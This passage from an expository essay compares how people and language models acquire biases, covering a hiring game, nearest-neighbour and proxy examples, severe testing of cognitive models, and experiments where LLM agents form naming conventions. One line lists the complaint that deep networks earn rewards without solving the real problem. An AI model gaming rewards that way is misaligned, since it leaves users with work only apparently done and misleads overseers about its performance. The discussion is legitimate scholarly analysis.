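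Uncertainty is a separate matter, since a group can be unknown without being bad. A model may be able to distinguish one success in one attempt from nine successes in ten attempts, yet choose without using that difference. This is a real possibility because Gemma correctly calculated a bonus for uncertainty and then often chose as though the bonus were not there. Its errors also show that a model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to how it chooses.

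### Lock-in within a conversation

The model's weights do not change during the game. Everything it has learned about Tufas is in the text of the conversation, and a new conversation starts from the same weights without that text. In one sense this bias is much easier to undo than a person's, because deleting the history removes it completely. The variation between runs is therefore path dependence without any lasting change to the model.

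Within one conversation, the bias may be harder to shift. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' suffix failures, the model permanently stops choosing the best option, which has the form of lock-in. But a model that never tries an option gets no new evidence about it, so these failures do not show that the model would fail to update on such evidence. The 80-round game has the same limitation, because the models' own choices determined which groups they got evidence about.

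The same test for lock-in would work for both people and models. For a model, researchers could write ten successful hires from a neglected group into the conversation, either before or after the 40 rounds, and compare the effects. There is no strong reason to expect the same result from people and models, because people can forget or misremember their early rounds, while a model has an exact record of them in the conversation.

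The bias could also outlast the conversation if some of its text is reused. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and a note such as "Aimas do better in manual work" would bring the conclusion into the next conversation without the few results it was based on. 快刀青衣 points out that hiring tools are beginning to feed past hires and performance reviews into later recommendations, although Wu and colleagues tested no real applications. Clearing the conversation would then leave the skewed records in place, as with the crime data that patrols collect. If a company fine-tuned its next model on those records, the new model would learn a bias that began with an earlier model's chance results.

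## Whether a shared mechanism justifies comparing people and models

Researchers compare biases in people and models partly because they hope to learn about one from the other. Models are cheap to test and easy to alter, while psychologists have decades of results on people. The argument for carrying findings across has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People and models show the same bias.
2. The same mechanism produces it in both.
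3. So findings about the bias in one, including ways to reduce it, also hold for the other.

In some of the earlier cases, people and models behaved differently. Most language models learned a second language no worse when they started it late, and newer chatbots showed a reversed framing effect. Where the behaviour does match, the argument for comparing people and models depends on what counts as the same mechanism and how anyone could tell whether they share it.

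### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The *computational* level describes what task the system performs and why. The *algorithmic* level describes the steps it follows and the form in which it stores information. The *implementational* level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps, such as neurons or computer chips.

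Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. For example, Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method can both perform the task in Toma City, but they follow different procedures, which is why only Thompson sampling can favour one of several equal groups indefinitely. A person with a notebook and a table of random numbers could carry out Thompson sampling by hand, using the same procedure as a computer but different machinery.

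If a mechanism is the set of parts and operations that produce an outcome, people and models must share at least a procedure, not just a task, to share a mechanism. Whether they share a procedure depends on how finely we describe it. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) points out that modern processors predict which instructions they will need next and run them early, so the steps the hardware takes can differ from those the programmer wrote.

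The claim that people and models have similar machinery is harder to support. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) notes that artificial networks, loosely inspired by biological ones, seem to come closer to describing how the brain physically works than older models built from symbols and rules do. But the resemblance has clear limits, since a network trained on blurred images has no counterpart to the enzyme that helps reopen the critical period in adult mice.

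### Judging by age without a rule about age

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that people and programs can acquire biases through similar procedures. Her main example is a *nearest-neighbour* program, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar cases in its training data and giving it the most common label among them.

Suppose the program has to predict from age alone who is good with computers. Of the ten people in its training data, those aged 24, 31, 38, 44, 49 and 67 are good with computers, and those aged 58, 63, 71 and 76 are bad with them. To classify a 68-year-old, the program finds the five people closest in age, who are 67, 71, 63, 76 and 58. Four of the five are bad with computers, so it predicts that the 68-year-old is too. It predicts that a 40-year-old is good with them.

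The program only measures distances and counts votes, yet it behaves as if it contained a rule that older people are bad with computers. Johnson calls such a bias *truly implicit*. The data could be skewed because a programmer collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media, or because the programmer labelled older people unfairly. The data might also be an accurate sample of a society in which older people have had fewer chances to learn.

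Johnson then describes two colleagues who both assume that Jan, an elderly academic, needs help joining a video call. One says that elderly people are bad with computers. The other sincerely denies believing this and cannot explain why she offered to help. She may have an unconscious belief about the elderly, or she may be comparing Jan with people she has met, much as the program does. In the second case, her mind contains no statement of the stereotype.

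This shows that one procedure could produce the bias in both a person and a program, but not that it does so in people. The nearest-neighbour program is also unusually easy to correct. If we add three people aged 66, 69 and 70 who are good with computers, the vote on the 68-year-old becomes four to one in favour. The order in which the examples arrive makes no difference, and deleting an example removes its influence completely. A person, however, may remember early encounters better than later ones, or avoid people who would be counterexamples. So even if the colleague judges Jan by comparison with other people, her bias could be locked in when the program's is not.

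### The proxy problem

Hiding people's ages from the program often fails as a remedy because of *proxies*, features that look harmless but are correlated with the hidden one. Johnson's example is trust in Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of about 65.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that half the population is old, and that 70 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people are bad with computers. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the old and 20 per cent of the young trust Fox News, and that within each age group this trust has nothing to do with skill. Then 60 per cent of those who trust the channel are bad with computers, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. A program that makes the likeliest prediction from each kind of information gets these results:

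| Information used | Old people judged bad | Young people judged bad | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Trust in Fox News | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Hiding age leaves most of the disparity in place, and removing the proxy as well makes the predictions less accurate. Johnson argues that people face the same dilemma. A philosophy department that removes names from job applications may still rely on publication records. Women are about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty but write 14 to 16 per cent of the papers, so judging candidates by publications puts them at a disadvantage. But a committee that ignored publications would lose information it normally considers relevant.

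One response is to change the examples so that the proxy no longer predicts the outcome. For humans, this could mean meeting more people who do not fit the stereotype. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution, because the correlations come from society.

The proxy problem can affect both people and programs, whether or not they share a mechanism. It arises from correlations in the data, so it would affect any learner that used them to make accurate predictions. Johnson also cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three intuitive standards of fairness usually conflict when groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect. The proof applies to both human judges and programs, however they reach their decisions.

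### Whether bias is a natural kind

Johnson makes the broader claim that bias is a *natural kind*, a category whose members have enough in common to support general findings, as samples of gold do. On her account, a bias is whatever guides a learner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the flat image on the retina fits many three-dimensional scenes, and the visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias, and Johnson regards social stereotypes as another form of it.

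*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024), a later survey of attempts to unify the concept, compares this *functional* account with the philosopher Thomas Kelly's *norm-theoretic* one. Kelly defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes every bias a fault of some kind. In Johnson's example, three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics. One believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Another believes in equality but finds Mary unsuitable for reasons she can't state. The third is a program trained on the careers of past students. On the functional account, they share a bias because all three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. On Kelly's account, we also need to know which norm each has broken, for instance by ignoring Mary's excellent grades.

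The functional account makes it easier to say that people and models have the same bias, but it weakens the inference that the same remedies would work for both. In the survey's example, someone treats men as dangerous. The bias might arise in perception, because films and news reports have taught the person's visual system to associate men with weapons, or it might come from a belief that men are dangerous by nature. Johnson suggests that counterexamples would work better against the first cause and reasoned argument against the second. Even within the same person, treating one cause could leave the other unchanged.

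The philosophers Khalidi and Mugg doubt that cognitive biases form a natural kind, because they look for a common causal process and do not expect to find one. Johnson replies that her notion of a kind is broader and depends on the role bias plays in explanations, some of which are not causal. That may justify keeping a single concept of bias. But anyone choosing a remedy needs to know the causes, and for that purpose Khalidi and Mugg's stricter standard seems right.

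Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson considers only biased data and so avoids the question of whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson gives the example of Toronto-area school boards that assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. There were too few teachers at first, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was accurate, so the fault lay in using alphabetical order to allocate scarce teachers rather than in the data.

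The false stereotypes in Toma City are also hard to blame on a biased society, because the groups there are equally helpful and the skewed sample comes from the chooser's rule for deciding whom to meet. Two learners may therefore have the same bias even though one copied it from skewed data and the other skewed its own data through its choices, and cleaning the training data would help only the first.

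### What matching behaviour can prove

Even if a shared procedure would justify applying a remedy for one to the other, someone has to show that people and models share one. Guest and Martin examined how neuroscientists draw conclusions about brains from artificial networks. They found that researchers often assume that a model does what people do if it matches human behaviour or brain activity, and so treat a match as proof that it does.

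The conclusion follows from the premises, but the assumption that a model which matches people's behaviour must work as they do is false. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so we can't learn how the second works by opening the first. Researchers can defend the reverse assumption, that a model which works as people do will match their behaviour. But inferring the first assumption from the second is a fallacy known as *affirming the consequent*. It is like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when someone may have washed the street.

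A mismatch should then be stronger evidence than a match, since a model that worked like a person would have matched. Guest and Martin find that researchers seldom reason this way. For example, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs a better design or different training, and still count its successes as evidence that it resembles the brain.

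Guest and Martin object to treating a match as proof. They acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy, and science could hardly do without it. How much a match supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely the match would have been without one.

The hiring game provides an example. Suppose we want to know whether a model learns from success or only copies its earlier choices. A learner repeats a choice 90 per cent of the time after a success and 10 per cent of the time after a failure. A copier repeats it 90 per cent of the time whatever happened. If we see the choices but not which hires succeeded, we should expect the following:

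| Chance that a hire succeeds | Learner repeats its choice | Copier repeats its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. When most hires succeed, seeing the model repeat a choice lowers the probability that it learns from reward only from 50 to 48 per cent. When most hires fail, seeing it switch raises that probability to 89 per cent. Philosophers of science call a test *severe* if a false claim would probably fail it, so watching for repeated choices in a game where nearly everyone succeeds is not a severe test of learning from reward.

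*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes how the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied this standard to image networks. They found remarkably weak evidence that these networks recognise objects in a human-like way. Many researchers infer this similarity from the networks' accuracy, which is about the same as people's.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that models should have to explain experiments in which researchers change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions. Supporters of neural networks point out that they are the most accurate models at classifying photographs and the best at predicting which mistakes people make. But a network might predict people's errors well because it relies on features that happen to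 accompany the ones people use, and only an experiment that separates the two would reveal this.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend the networks as a general framework for psychology, arguing that researchers can use them to study the full range of mental representations and processes while still examining individual findings. Breadth gives the framework some support, since fewer rival explanations will fit a hundred different results than will fit one. But if most of the results come from similar photographs, each additional result adds little evidence.

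### What a network's starting weights can hide

A network that learns as people do could still mislead researchers about why people learn that way. Researchers often treat a network's design as a hypothesis about the mind, so if one design learns a task from a few examples and another doesn't, the first seems to contain something that human learners need.

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested whether different starting weights could have the same effect. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related tasks rather than just one. After each round, the program adjusts the network's starting weights so that the network will need fewer examples to learn the next task.

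Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models with several common designs. Good starting weights greatly reduced the differences between designs and sometimes eliminated them, though every design still did badly on problems far from those it was trained on. On problems closer to the training ones, researchers who compared designs only from random starting weights would have overestimated how much the design mattered.

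The experiment included no human data, so it can't show which starting point is more realistic. Nobody knows whether a child's brain starts out like a random network, and evolution may have prepared it somewhat as meta-learning prepares a model. In the second-language experiments, the Transformers that showed no critical period started from random weights, so they are weak evidence about how experience alone would affect a learner that started in the same state as a child.

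### Fair comparisons

People and models can also seem more different than they are if researchers judge them by different standards. Buckner (2023), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that four common complaints about deep networks each involve a biased comparison. The complaints are that the networks need too much data, fail on slightly altered inputs, are impossible to interpret, and earn rewards without solving the real problem.

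An earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes part of the problem to *anthropofabulation*, which means measuring other creatures or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Psychologists who study animals have long guarded against seeing human abilities that are not there, but have only recently begun to worry about the opposite mistake. The draft suggests that AI researchers have likewise examined machines sceptically but paid little attention to how they choose and score the human performance used for comparison.

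Models should be compared with what people actually do. Many of the Toma City participants, like the models, settled on a group after a little early luck, and the police captains in Colombia often ignored information about reporting rates that they could look up. This behavior undermines the objection that the hiring results can be dismissed because a model merely repeats whatever worked, while a person forms a considered view of each group.

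Unequal conditions can also create false differences. Pretrained models seemed to ignore misleading cues when researchers tested them in a chat format they could barely use, but not when the researchers dropped that format. In the hiring game, only the models had an exact record of every earlier round.

The opposite error is to assume that a test measures the same thing in people and models. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that a test designed for people may not be valid for a model, which might have memorised similar questions or found a shortcut. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) argues against correcting one prejudice with another, and quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

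Buckner's defence rebuts some poor arguments for denying that people and models are alike. It does not show that they use the same procedure in any particular case, and a fair test may show that they don't.

### Conventions among language models

A series of experiments with groups of language models is a hard case for the argument, because the models closely resemble people in some respects and not at all in others. Groups of people can settle on a shared name for something without anyone organising them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether copies of a model would do the same.

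In the main version, a program repeatedly paired up 24 copies of a model, or *agents*, at random. Both agents in a pair chose from the same ten letters, which each saw in a random order. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group. For all four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter, and three of them took no more than about 15 rounds.

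A simple mathematical model in which no name has an advantage predicted the rise in agreement well. People also converged in earlier experiments with games of this kind. If chance encounters alone decided the winner, each letter should win about a tenth of the runs, whereas the same letter should win every time if the agents had a fixed preference.

The result was "neither uniform nor deterministic". Different letters won in different runs, so history mattered, but some won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the group always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred A from the start. That convention was not path dependent, and on Page's account neither was the success of the petrol car. An observer who saw only the smooth rise in agreement could not tell which of these processes had produced it.

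The unequal results with ten letters are harder to explain, because agents from two of the models had no significant preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first encounter, 48.7 per cent in its second and 56.3 per cent in its third. Only the last figure differed significantly from an even split.

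By the third encounter, the agent was responding differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. After first playing M against Q, and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q 85 per cent of the time, but this one did so only 45 per cent of the time. Later encounters reinforced the small advantage for M until the group agreed on it.

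Ashery and colleagues' agents would have passed the single-vacancy test that Wu and colleagues used to look for built-in preferences. A model can have a preference that appears only once it has a history to respond to, so an even first choice in the hiring game does not prove that chance produced everything that followed.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly the groups held to a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from about 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents, so that convention was not locked in.

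People and models do the same task, and both reach agreement through local encounters. Ashery and colleagues suggest that the collective preference for certain names may be specific to language models, and call for more tests with people. Someone running a group of agents could reasonably expect a convention to form, but could not use the human results to predict which one would form or how many dissenters could change it.

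### Prediction, explanation, remedies and blame

How similar a model must be to people depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model can *predict* what people will do if it behaves like them in the relevant conditions, even if its procedure is completely different. But its predictions are then likely to fail in new conditions where the two procedures give different answers.

To explain human behaviour, a model has to share the procedure that produces it. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that neuroscience would lose important insights if prediction replaced explanation. A doctor may predict that the drug L-DOPA will ease Parkinson's symptoms without knowing why, but an explanation has to give the cause.

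For the same remedy to work on people and models, they must be similar in the part of the decision that the remedy changes. A bonus for diverse hires should work on any person or model that understands the bonus and tries to earn it, however they choose. Deleting the record of earlier hires works on a model but not on a manager who remembers them. Even a remedy that works on both may not work equally well, as the different responses to the diversity bonus suggest. Trials on models can help researchers decide which remedies to test on people, but they can't replace those tests.

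Even a complete match in mechanism would not settle whether a person and a model deserve the same blame. Stinson separates where a bias is located in a system from who is responsible for it, and uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness and negligence. Reckless people knowingly create an unreasonable risk, while negligent people fail to notice a risk that they should have noticed. Two managers could form the same false stereotype in the same way, but we would blame one more if a colleague had already shown him the figures. Johnson accepts that theories of responsibility might separate human from machine bias, and adds that human biases might turn out to depend on feelings that machines lack.

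### The earlier cases compared

The table covers the cases that have a human or animal counterpart. It leaves out networks trained from different seeds and the timing of safety data, which researchers have studied only in models.

| Case | Level shared | Evidence | What may be carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early blur in networks and poor early vision in animals | Task; perhaps competition between pathways as part of the procedure | Similar sensitivity curves, and critical periods in networks without brain chemistry | Ideas for experiments, such as silencing the stronger pathway; not drugs or changes in step size |
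| Primacy bias in reinforcement learning and human first impressions | None established | A similar description of the behaviour, with no direct comparison | The question of whether repeated rehearsal of early events also affects people |
| Second languages | Task | Late starts did little harm to most models, and human-like effects appeared when researchers reduced plasticity | A counterexample to the claim that every successful learner has a critical period; not advice on teaching |
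| Framing, anchoring and word associations | None established | Similar answers in some models, which could have copied them from text | Measurements of the associations in human writing; not remedies for people |
| Crime forecasts and police officers | Procedure, in outline | Software and many officers treat selectively collected records as a fair sample | The need to correct for how the data arose; officers may still reject the correction |
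| Toma City participants and Thompson sampling | Task, and probably part of the procedure | People who chose their own partners formed more unequal estimates, and more failures reduced the bias | Predictions about when people will stop exploring; not whether their beliefs are locked in |
| Toma City participants and language models | Task; procedure unknown | Both sorted equal groups into different jobs, but the models did so more sharply and responded differently to remedies | Remedies to try, with separate tests on people and models |
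| Naming conventions | Task, and local reinforcement as part of the procedure | Both reached agreement without central direction, but models favoured certain names | The expectation that a convention will form; not the winning name or the size of minority needed to change it |
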